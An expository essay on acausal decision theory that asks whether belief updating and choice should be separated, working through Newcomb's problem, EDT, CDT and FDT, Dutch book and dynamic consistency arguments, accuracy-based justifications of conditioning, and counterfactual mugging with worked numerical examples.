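# Belief Updating and Choice in Acausal Decision Theory: Whether the Two Should Be Separated

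## What does it mean to settle beliefs first and choices second?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. In most versions, the agent first works out what to believe, given everything it has observed, then applies a rule that uses those beliefs to pick an option.

Acausal decision theories give weight to links between a choice and the world that are not effects of the choice. The standard example is an accurate prediction, made yesterday, of what someone will choose today. Settling beliefs before choices causes trouble in these theories because an agent can sometimes update its beliefs by the textbook rule, choose the best option by those beliefs, and still turn down a deal it would have accepted beforehand. Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the beliefs, in the rule for choosing, or in settling beliefs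 before choosing.

### The two-stage picture

A probability measures how confident an agent is in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

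The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walk in uncertain weather. To put numbers on it, suppose a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a wet walk without one is worth 0, and any walk with one is worth 7. If the chance of rain is 0.2, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Taking it has an expected utility of 7, so leaving it at home is the better choice.

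Now the agent looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. Suppose that clouds come before 80% of wet walks and 20% of dry ones. The standard way to take this in is conditioning (or updating): after learning E, the agent replaces its probability for each claim A with the probability of A given E,

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Clouds with rain and clouds without rain each had a probability of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2), so rain now has a probability of 0.5. The agent's earlier probabilities are its prior, and the new ones are its posterior. Under the posterior, going without the umbrella is worth only 5, so the agent takes the umbrella.

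This example shows the two stages. Evidence raised the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5, and the choice rule then took 0.5 as an input. The rule would have given the same answer if the 0.5 had come from a weather forecast or a hunch.

An act is a single option at a single moment, such as taking the umbrella. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "umbrella if cloudy, no umbrella if clear". With two acts and two possible observations, there are four policies. A branch is one way the world could go after a chance event, in this case cloudy or clear. Once the agent has seen clouds, the clear branch has a posterior probability of zero, so whatever the agent's policy would have earned there drops out of the sum.

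An agent is updateful if it uses its posterior to choose. An updateless agent uses its prior to evaluate whole policies, and it follows the best one even after making new observations.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways to suppose an act

In the umbrella example, the act has nothing to do with the weather, but probabilities often depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. So an agent needs the probability of each outcome *if* it performs the act, and decision theorists have argued for half a century about what that "if" means.

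Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the usual test case. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) applies three decision theories to this problem.

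Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. The agent conditions on each act as if it had just learned that it would perform it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box.

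Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects. The agent imagines the act being set from outside and lets only its effects change. The prediction is in the past, so the chance that the box is full stays at p whatever the agent does. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent usually gets only $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrational people.

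Functional decision theory (FDT) judges an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe doing the same sum. If we suppose that one gives a different answer, we should suppose that the other does too. Likewise, when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines the prediction changing as well. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so the agent takes one box.

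EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, and they disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because a lesion doesn't compute anything and so can't mirror the agent's reasoning. But FDT needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account.

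All three theories maximise expected utility. Their followers can agree on every fact about the boxes and on the value of each dollar but still choose differently, because they suppose different things when they evaluate an act. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, describes such theories as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

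Taken as a rule for making one choice, none of the three ideas contains an argument about how beliefs should change after an observation, or anything about how today's choice should fit with yesterday's plan. These omissions matter more for the two-stage picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the classical theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, which concern a "one shot only" decision.

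The published version of FDT combines a position on updating with a position on what to suppose. A CDT agent conditions on what it observes, but an FDT agent, in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, does not. It instead changes which variable it intervenes on, from "the output of my procedure" to "the output of my procedure given this observation", and leaves the probabilities of the other branches unchanged.

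### Supposing, learning and keeping to a plan

A full theory needs three distinct rules. A supposition rule specifies what would hold if an agent took a given action. A learning rule specifies what the agent should believe after seeing new evidence. A third rule links choices over time, and settles what happens when a plan that looked best in the morning no longer looks best in the afternoon.

Supposing and learning are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is sometimes identical. Philosophers distinguish two modes of supposing. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) explains that in the indicative mode, we ask what we would expect on learning that the supposition was true. In the subjunctive mode, we ask how things would be if it were true.

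Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, give a numerical example of the difference between indicative and subjunctive supposition. Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.005, and she supposes that the fire alarm goes off. In the indicative mode, her probability of a fire rises to 0.032. In the subjunctive mode, she treats the alarm as if a small miracle had set it off, so her probability of a fire stays at 0.005. In both modes, she becomes 98% confident that everyone will evacuate the building, because the alarm causes the evacuation.

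EDT supposes acts in the indicative mode, whereas CDT supposes them in the subjunctive. An EDT agent therefore conditions both on what it has seen and on each act it is considering, and the two operations have the same mathematical form. But it conditions on each act only temporarily. The agent supposes that it takes one box, notes the value, then discards the supposition and tries the next act. Yudkowsky and Soares liken these hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. The agent keeps its observations, so after it conditions on the clouds, it excludes the clear branch from every later calculation.

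People also seem to treat supposing and learning differently. *Updating* (Tentori, 2012) reports three experiments in which supposing that B was true moved people's confidence in A less than learning B did. People may not reason as they ought to, but this is still a reason to be wary of theories that treat supposing and learning as one operation.

Ulysses is the stock example for the rule that links choices over time. He wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A naive chooser sets off unrestrained on the plan that looks best and gets stuck on the island. A sophisticated chooser predicts his change of heart and has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan he first judged best, whatever he now prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether resolute choice makes sense, since choosing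 against one's preferences seems to "defy the very notion of preference". Neither a supposition rule nor a learning rule determines which kind of chooser an agent should be. Resoluteness also differs from updatelessness, because a resolute agent updates and then keeps to a plan it made, while an updateless agent evaluates policies from the prior whether or not it ever made a plan.

An old forum argument states the two-stage picture clearly and shows how natural it is. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Wei Dai (2010) wrote that Bayesian updating is the wrong thing to do in some situations. One reader could not see how this was a problem for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. The reader argued that TDT tells an agent what to do given its beliefs, and that any updating happens before TDT is applied, so a bad update is a separate error.

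TDT's way of supposing acts does not protect the agent from the bad update, though the reader also hoped it would. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for money after a coin has landed tails. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid out only to an agent that pays on tails. TDT agents refuse to pay because they already assign heads probability zero when they start supposing, and a supposition rule that starts from the updated beliefs gives the payout on heads no weight.

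### Updating as an axis of its own

If these questions really are separate, it should be possible to vary the answers one at a time. Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a map of this kind in a 2021 conversation with colleagues and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. He pictured a cube with three axes:

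- algorithm or physical object: whether the agent thinks of itself as a procedure that may run in many places, or as one body;
- causal or evidential: whether it evaluates options with interventions or by conditioning;
- updateless or updateful: whether it evaluates them from a prior or with all its information.

Garrabrant thought FDT was mostly about the algorithm axis and the causal–evidential axis was more controversial. His colleague Abram Demski wanted a finer division, because an agent might accept that it controls all its copies and still evaluate single acts when it should evaluate its policy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith then asked for a case that distinguishes an agent that evaluates policies but still updates from an updateless one, and Demski gave counterfactual mugging as an example.

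MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make this more exact. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each event, with arrows for direct causes. A mechanised graph adds a second node behind each event for whatever governs it. Behind the agent's decision D sits its decision rule R, which maps observations to acts. Write O for what the agent observes, U for utility, E for expected value and "do" for an intervention. The theories then maximise different quantities:

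- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

The last line replaces the decision with a decision rule and drops the observation. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows why both changes matter. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave behind the $1,000 in the first. EDT and CDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since the money is plainly there. But the predictor usually anticipates this, so they rarely see the million, and their expected winnings are $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 behind can expect $990,010. EDT and CDT agents would both pay to commit themselves in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they could.

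MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent will act as it would have bound itself to act only if it chooses a decision rule, rather than an act, and also stops conditioning on what it sees. For example, if a causal agent chooses a rule but still conditions on the full box, the million is already fixed, and the rule "take both" wins by $1,000. If it stops conditioning but still chooses an act, taking both again wins by $1,000, because the prediction depends on the rule behind the act, and intervening on the act doesn't change that rule. The agent's choice affects the prediction only if it makes both changes.

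Their results for six combinations also include a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
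| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Only updatelessness makes a difference in the transparent column. Updateless CDT, for example, keeps an ordinary physical notion of cause and defects against its twin, but still leaves the $1,000 behind. The table has six rows rather than the eight that Garrabrant's cube would suggest, because MacDermott and colleagues merge his algorithm axis into the choice between two notions of causation. They point out that, for an evidential agent, evidence about its own decision is already evidence about what similar agents decide elsewhere.

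The second change, telling an agent to stop conditioning, is the strange one. Decision theorists are used to arguing about whether to evaluate acts or rules, but this change tells the agent to choose as though it didn't know something it does know. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, makes that instruction explicit. Perhaps rational agents just need such a rule in addition to their theories of belief and choice. Or perhaps they need it only because the two-stage picture settles beliefs before the choice begins, and so discards something the choice still required. The question is whether an account that settles belief and choice together could do without the extra rule, or whether it would need an equivalent one.

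## When does updating first give the same choices as planning ahead?

In most decisions, updateful and updateless choice lead to the same acts. An agent that waits for an observation, conditions on it and takes the best act does what the best policy chosen in advance prescribes. A few lines of algebra show why, and what conditions a decision must meet for this to hold.

### Why the sum splits

Write o for the event that the agent makes a certain observation, s for a state of the world, and π for a policy, so that π(o) is the act the policy assigns to o. Suppose the payoff U depends only on the state and on the act the agent takes after the observation it actually makes. Under the prior, the policy is worth

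V(π) = Σ_o Σ_s P(s and o) × U(s, π(o)).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(s and o) = P(o) × P(s | o). Since P(o) is the same for every s, it can move outside the inner sum:

V(π) = Σ_o P(o) × [ Σ_s P(s | o) × U(s, π(o)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act π(o) under the posterior. Each observation contributes one term to the sum, and the act for that observation appears only in that term, so the agent can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. P(o) is a positive constant, so it does not affect which act is best. The best policy therefore assigns to each observation the act with the highest posterior expected utility, which is the same act an agent would choose after conditioning on that observation.

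*The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* derives the same result for natural selection, which requires no deliberation. Here the policy is an organism's way of responding to signals from its environment, and the payoff is its expected reproductive output. Under the fittest policy, the organism responds to each signal with the action that has the highest expected output given that signal. It therefore behaves as if it conditioned on the signal and maximised expected utility, whether or not it has any beliefs.

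Economists often use this result. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020), which studies a sender who chooses what information a receiver will get, points out that a receiver who conditions on the message and maximises expected utility makes the same choices whether they plan for every possible message in advance or wait for the message before choosing.

### The umbrella again

In a new version of the umbrella example, rain has a probability of 0.4. A forecast of "rain" or "dry" is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1, getting wet lowers it by 5, and anyone with an umbrella stays dry.

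The forecast is "rain" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and "dry" with probability 0.56. Carrying the umbrella after a "rain" forecast adds −0.44 to the value of the walker's policy. If she leaves it at home after that forecast, she gets wet if rain falls. A "rain" forecast followed by rain has probability 0.32, so leaving the umbrella adds −1.60. After a "dry" forecast, carrying it adds −0.56. Leaving it adds −0.40, because a "dry" forecast followed by rain has probability 0.08. The value of each policy is the sum of two of these numbers, one for each forecast.

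| Policy | Term for "rain" forecast | Term for "dry" forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | −0.44 | −0.40 | −0.84 |
| Always carry | −0.44 | −0.56 | −1.00 |
| Never carry | −1.60 | −0.40 | −2.00 |
| Do the opposite | −1.60 | −0.56 | −2.16 |

Now suppose the walker doesn't compare policies, but waits for the forecast, updates on it, and then chooses. If the forecast is "rain", her probability of rain rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. Carrying the umbrella costs her 1 and leaving it costs 3.64 on average, so she carries it. If the forecast is "dry", her probability of rain falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14. Leaving the umbrella costs 0.71 on average, which is less than 1, so she leaves it. She therefore follows the forecast, which is the best of the four policies.

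### What the result assumes

The derivation used more than the definition of conditional probability. It needs all of the following:

- The payoff after one observation doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes after another. Counterfactual mugging breaks this condition, since the payout on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.
- The policy doesn't affect P(o), or the probabilities of the states given o. (An act may still have ordinary effects, which the agent can include in the expected utility of that act.) In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent's policy changes how likely it is to see the million, so the weights in the sum change along with the policy.
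- The agent can combine acts freely. If the only umbrella shop in town rents by the year and insists that customers carry the umbrella every day, the walker can't follow the forecast, and the best she can get is −1.
- Every observation has a positive probability. When P(o) is zero, the term for o is zero whatever the agent does, so planning places no limit on the act.
- The agent maximises expected utility, with the same utilities and the same prior at both times. Ulysses fails this condition, because the sirens change what he wants.

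Most everyday decisions satisfy these conditions at least roughly. The first two matter most for acausal decision theory, because an accurate predictor can break them without the agent being confused or changing its mind. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* uses the payoff condition to define which problems are fair tests of each theory. A problem is a fair test of an updateful theory if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the inputs it actually received. For an updateless theory, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do given any other input.

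### The bookmaker's argument for conditioning

So far the walker has conditioned because that is the textbook rule. One old argument for this rule is that anyone who updates in another way will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Such a set is called a Dutch book, or a diachronic Dutch book if the bets come at different times.

Suppose the walker has the prior above, but after a "rain" forecast she moves her probability of rain only to 0.5, instead of the 0.73 that conditioning would give. She accepts any bet whose expected payoff, by her current probabilities, is zero or better. Before the forecast, a bookmaker offers her a bet that is void if the forecast is "dry". If the forecast is "rain", she wins $3 if it rains and loses $8 if it stays dry. Her expected gain is 0.32 × 3 − 0.12 × 8 = 0, so she accepts.

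The forecast is "rain", and the bookmaker offers her a second bet, in which she loses $3 if it rains and wins $3 if it doesn't. Her new probability of rain is 0.5, so this bet is fair too, and she accepts it. She can't come out ahead, because the two bets cancel if it rains and leave her down $5 if it doesn't.

To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also offers her a small bet before the forecast. She wins $1 if a dry day follows a "rain" forecast and loses 12 cents otherwise. Her expected gain is 0.12 × $1 − 0.88 × $0.12, or just over a cent, so she accepts. In total, she now loses $4 if a dry day follows a "rain" forecast and 12 cents in every other case.

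These numbers follow the general method of *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012), which shows that if an agent gives every possible outcome a positive probability, a Dutch book against it exists exactly when it fails to condition. The split sum shows why agents that do condition are safe. If a bet has a non-negative expected payoff under the posterior after o, multiplying that expectation by P(o) gives the bet's expected payoff under the prior, which is also non-negative. The same is true of any collection of such bets, so no collection can lose in every state, because its expected payoff would then be negative.

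That step works only if a bet offered after o pays nothing in the branches that o rules out. Weinstein builds this into his definition of a bet and calls it a conventional requirement. He says it loses nothing of substance, since the agent would ignore payoffs in impossible states anyway. He is right about ordinary bookmakers, but not about one who is also a perfect predictor. Suppose that after a "rain" forecast such a bookmaker offers the walker $1, and in the "dry" branch he charges her $100 if she is someone who would have taken it. After a "dry" forecast he does the same with the branches swapped. A walker who conditions perfectly and judges each offer by its payoffs in the branches still open takes the dollar both times, and ends up $99 poorer whatever the forecast.

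The argument has weaknesses even with ordinary bookmakers. Conditioning can be absurdly rigid. In Weinstein's example, someone who starts out certain that a coin is fair must still think the next flip is 50–50 after seeing 100 heads in a row. Weinstein shows that an agent who rarely departs from the rule risks only a small guaranteed loss, at most the probability it initially gave to such a departure multiplied by the most it wagers along any sequence of events. An agent with a 1% chance of abandoning its model therefore risks a sure loss of at most 1% of that maximum wager. He also cites work by Border and Segal in which a bookmaker does better with odds that break Bayes' rule, because strategic considerations about bettors' beliefs outweigh the danger of a Dutch book.

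### Conditioning as the price of consistency

Economists now tend to start from dynamic consistency, which they define as a relation between preferences, instead of from an argument about a bookmaker. If two bets differ only in what they pay if an event E occurs, then according to *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019), the agent's comparison between them "should remain the same after learning event E occurs".

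This condition leads to Bayes' rule very quickly. Let the walker's utility be linear in money, and suppose that after a "rain" forecast she would swap a ticket worth $1 if it rains for q dollars in cash, and back again. Her q is then her new probability of rain. Dynamic consistency requires that she was already indifferent, before the forecast, between $1 in the event of a "rain" forecast followed by rain and q dollars in the event of a "rain" forecast. Whatever the two bets pay after a "dry" forecast is the same for both, so it cancels. That leaves

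P(rain and "rain" forecast) = q × P("rain" forecast),

which makes q equal to 0.32 / 0.44. She has to condition.

Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, proved the full version, which starts from preferences alone and derives both the probabilities and the rule for updating them. As *Conservative Updating* (2021) summarises it, an agent that maximises expected utility at every stage updates by Bayes' rule if and only if it satisfies dynamic consistency and a condition called consequentialism. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, defines consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the moral theory, as the requirement that preferences after an observation don't depend on past actions, forgone payoffs or events that failed to occur. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton had reached a similar conclusion in 1993 without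 assuming expected utility. According to Weinstein, they showed that a dynamically consistent agent must be Bayesian so long as its one-off decisions rest on beliefs of some kind.

These theorems constrain how an agent's beliefs at different times fit together, but they don't ensure that the beliefs are accurate. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates the standard result as saying that any dynamically consistent agent can be described as a Bayesian with its own, possibly mistaken, view of how the signals arise. The walker who moves to 0.5 after a "rain" forecast looked irrational because the forecast was 80% reliable under her prior. Had she thought it was right only 60% of the time, conditioning would have given her exactly 0.5.

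The theorems also don't cover events with probability zero. *Inertial Updating* (2023) notes that dynamic consistency places no restriction on beliefs after such an event, and calls this "a major drawback of the standard model".

The derivation of q uses the separability assumption to cancel the payoffs after a "dry" forecast. They cancel because the walker's two options differ only in the "rain" branch. In counterfactual mugging, "pay" and "refuse" differ in both branches, so the economists' axiom doesn't apply to them. An agent can satisfy the axiom, judge paying to be the best plan before the coin lands, and still refuse on tails. Dynamic consistency in the ordinary sense is a stronger requirement because the plan judged best in advance must agree with the act judged best at the time. The axiom guarantees this only when a choice in one branch doesn't affect the payoffs in the others.

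Expected utility also matters here, as Galanis shows with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because in each case they know the odds of the bet they prefer.

Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. This makes a bet on "black" the same as a bet on "black or yellow", and a bet on "red" the same as a bet on "red or yellow". The agent preferred "black" to "red", and both paid nothing on yellow, so dynamic consistency requires it to keep preferring black. But it also preferred "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and those paid the same on yellow too, so it must also prefer red. The agent can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of its earlier preferences, or by letting its choice depend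 on what it would have won had the ball been yellow, which violates consequentialism.

If the agent prefers black to red in advance but would abandon that preference and choose red on hearing "not yellow", it would rather not hear the announcement. Galanis proves that one half of dynamic consistency is equivalent to never wanting to avoid information in this way. In the umbrella example, by contrast, the forecast is worth 0.16 to the walker, who gets −0.84 with it and −1 without it.

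Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. A tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance moves, and a consequence at the end of every path. The agent's rule of behaviour must cover every finite tree. At each point, the agent must behave as it would if the rest of the tree were the entire problem. Only the consequences it can reach may matter, so two trees that offer the same consequences must lead to the same results. If the rule also meets a continuity condition, the agent must maximise expected utility and revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule as it moves through the tree.

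Treating the rest of the tree as the entire problem means cutting away the branches the agent didn't reach. This is harmless when the consequence at the end of each path depends only on the choices and chance events along that path. But in counterfactual mugging, the payout on heads depends on a choice on the tails path, and an ordinary decision tree can't represent such a payout.

Updateless decision theory came out of dissatisfaction with arguments like these. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an overview of the theory, lists Wei Dai's 2009 post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?* as background reading. An updateless agent satisfies Ghirardato's requirement that acts agree with plans, but it violates consequentialism because its preferences after tails depend on what its policy earns on heads, even though heads didn't happen.

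### Conditioning for the sake of accuracy

The economists Hanany and Klibanoff, who have devised update rules for agents like Ellsberg's, call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". Philosophers have developed a different justification that doesn't involve the agent's actions. They compare ways of updating by how accurate the agent's beliefs will be afterward.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the main argument, due to Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. It needs a way to score a belief. A popular choice is the squared distance from the truth, so that a probability of p in a claim incurs a penalty of (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. Suppose the walker plans to have probability x in rain after a "rain" forecast and y after a "dry" one. Her expected penalty is

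0.32(1 − x)² + 0.12x² + 0.08(1 − y)² + 0.48y².

The sum again splits into two parts, one with x and the other with y. Her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.156, when x = 0.32 / 0.44 and y = 0.08 / 0.56, the probabilities she would get by conditioning. It would be 0.179 if she moved only to 0.5 after a "rain" forecast, and 0.24 if she ignored the forecast and stayed at 0.4.

Greaves and Wallace prove this for every "strictly proper" score, one on which each set of probabilities gives itself a better expected score than it gives any alternative. They assume that the agent will learn exactly one of a known list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Miriam Schoenfield found that without this assumption, the best plan is to condition on the fact that one received the evidence, which may differ from conditioning on the evidence itself. Greaves and Wallace also assume that the agent maximises expected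 accuracy. Under Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility, which allows for risk aversion, the sum no longer splits in the same way. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed that the argument then supports a rule other than conditioning.

Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew add the accuracy of an agent's prior to the accuracy of its updating plan. They show, without maximising anything, that if the plan isn't to condition, some other prior and plan would have greater total accuracy in every possible state.

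Both arguments concern what an agent should *plan* to believe, and they leave open whether it must carry out the plan. Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *Dynamic rationality* that most philosophers he talks to don't think rationality directly links past and present beliefs. They think it requires only that beliefs fit the evidence one has now.

Two arguments in the encyclopedia entry are meant to close this gap by having the agent use its prior to pick new beliefs after the evidence has come in. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew tell the agent to maximise expected accuracy over only those states in which the evidence is true. Dmitri Gallow has it consider every state, but gives all beliefs the same neutral score wherever the evidence is false. Either way, the branches that the evidence ruled out have no effect on the choice of beliefs, by stipulation. An opponent of updating could object to the same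 stipulation in an argument about money, where a choice in one branch may lose money in another. The stipulation is easier to accept for accuracy, because the walker doesn't hold the beliefs she forms after a "rain" forecast in the "dry" branch, so they can't be inaccurate there.

The accuracy argument can still fail if the agent's beliefs affect what is true. In the encyclopedia's example, which was offered against a related argument, a mind-reader controls whether a claim is true. He makes it true if your probabilities are 0.8 for the claim and 0.1 for its negation. If you believe anything else, he arranges the facts to make you inaccurate. Your most accurate option is then to hold the first pair of probabilities, which are incoherent because they don't add up to 1.

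In counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair whatever the agent believes, and the predictor's payout on heads depends on whether the agent would hand over $100 on tails, not on its beliefs about the coin. An agent that has seen tails and assigns tails a probability of 1 gets a perfect score for accuracy, so the example doesn't weaken the case for forming beliefs by conditioning.

The case for *choosing* by updated beliefs depends on decision theory. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* suggests that no successful Dutch book defence of Bayesianism can be separated from decision theory, and the same holds for the theorems about dynamic consistency. Both kinds of argument recommend conditioning because of the choices it leads to, and both assume that choices in one branch don't affect payoffs in the others. The accuracy argument doesn't need that assumption, but it doesn't determine which probabilities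 an agent should use to weigh its options. For example, an agent that is certain the coin landed tails can still consider how much its policy was worth before the toss.

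## What goes wrong in counterfactual mugging?

Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the problem. A predictor called Omega, which never lies and never predicts wrongly, approaches an agent. Omega says it has just tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

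Nesov added conditions that rule out the easy reasons for paying:

- The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it had no chance to commit itself.
- Omega will never come back. If it did, even a CDT agent would have a reason to pay, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, because paying now would improve its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round.
- The coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, other versions of the agent exist in other worlds, but the coin lands tails in nearly all of those too. The agent can't tell itself that another copy is collecting the $10,000.

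### The sums before and after the toss

Before the toss, the policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth $0. If 1,000 agents who would pay each met Omega once, about 500 of them would lose $100 and about 500 would gain $10,000. A thousand refusers would leave with exactly what they brought.

After the toss, the agent conditions on tails, and its probability of heads falls to zero. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0, so the agent refuses.

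An agent that knew about the game in advance would want to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down. Refusing on tails would then cost more than the $100 Omega asks for, so even an updateful agent would pay. It would never forfeit the $1,000, and the contract would raise the expected value of the game from $0 to $4,950. The agent should therefore be willing to spend up to $4,950 on a contract that only makes it do what it would otherwise refuse to do.

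Unlike Ulysses, Nesov's agent doesn't expect its desires to change. It wants money before the toss and wants it just as much afterwards.

### Where the sum fails to split

Let x be 1 if the agent's policy is to pay on tails, and 0 if its policy is to refuse. The value of the policy is

V = 0.5 × 10,000x + 0.5 × (−100x).

The left-hand term is for heads and the right-hand term for tails. In the umbrella example, each act appeared in only one term, so the walker could maximise the terms separately. Here the agent has nothing to decide on heads. Whether it receives $10,000 depends on x, the act it would choose on tails.

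An updateful agent that has seen tails maximises only the tails term. It sets x to 0, which saves $50 in that term and loses $5,000 in the other. The $5,000 is the off-branch value of paying, which is the policy's expected utility, under the prior, from branches the agent's observations have ruled out. An agent can ignore off-branch value in an ordinary decision because it is the same whatever the agent does, but in counterfactual mugging it is $5,000 if the agent pays and $0 if it refuses.

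The other conditions for splitting the sum all hold. The coin is fair whatever the agent's policy, both results have positive probability, and the agent keeps the same prior and utilities throughout. The agent makes only one choice, so there can't be a restriction on combining acts.

A reader of Nesov's post proposed a more familiar version, which shows how much depends on the link between the branches. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. As another reader pointed out, the story doesn't say that Bob would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing ticket. If he would have handed it over regardless, a policy of not repaying him for a losing ticket is worth $50 more in advance than a policy of repaying him.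 You may still owe Bob the money, but the reason would be fairness or friendship.

Neither stage of the updateful agent's reasoning contains an obvious mistake. The coin did land tails, and Omega is honest, so a probability of 1 for tails is correct. Losing $100 is worse than losing nothing, so refusing maximises expected utility under that probability. More evidence or more careful arithmetic would not change the result. But the agent's policy is worth $4,950 less than the best one, because the choice rule uses only the posterior, which leaves out what the policy earns on heads.

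*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that an agent that selects whole policies can always choose to act as if it had conditioned on its observations, which is usually the best policy. But an agent that conditions first can't always act as if it had selected a policy. In Nesov's case, an agent that selects policies considers refusing and rejects it because its expected value is $0. Judged by the prior, selecting a policy never does worse than conditioning first and sometimes does better. Someone who has already seen tails may ask why the prior should still be the standard.

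The conflict depends on when the agent chooses. MacDermott and colleagues observe that it can't arise in a game written as a table in which each player makes a single choice that doesn't depend on any observation. If Nesov's agent had to choose "pay" or "refuse" once, before the toss, it would choose "pay" under CDT, EDT and FDT.

### Why a new supposition rule doesn't help

CDT, EDT and timeless decision theory (TDT) suppose acts in different ways, so one might hope that at least one of them would recommend paying. But once the agent has conditioned on tails, each theory computes the value of paying as

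0 × (payout on heads) + 1 × (−$100) = −$100.

The theories disagree only about the payout on heads. For a CDT agent, Omega's prediction is in the past, and paying now can't change it. For an EDT agent, paying is evidence that Omega would have predicted payment and handed over the $10,000. A TDT agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs "pay", which changes the prediction as well. The EDT and TDT agents both connect paying with a payout of $10,000 on heads, but they multiply that payout by the probability of heads, which is zero once they have updated on seeing tails.

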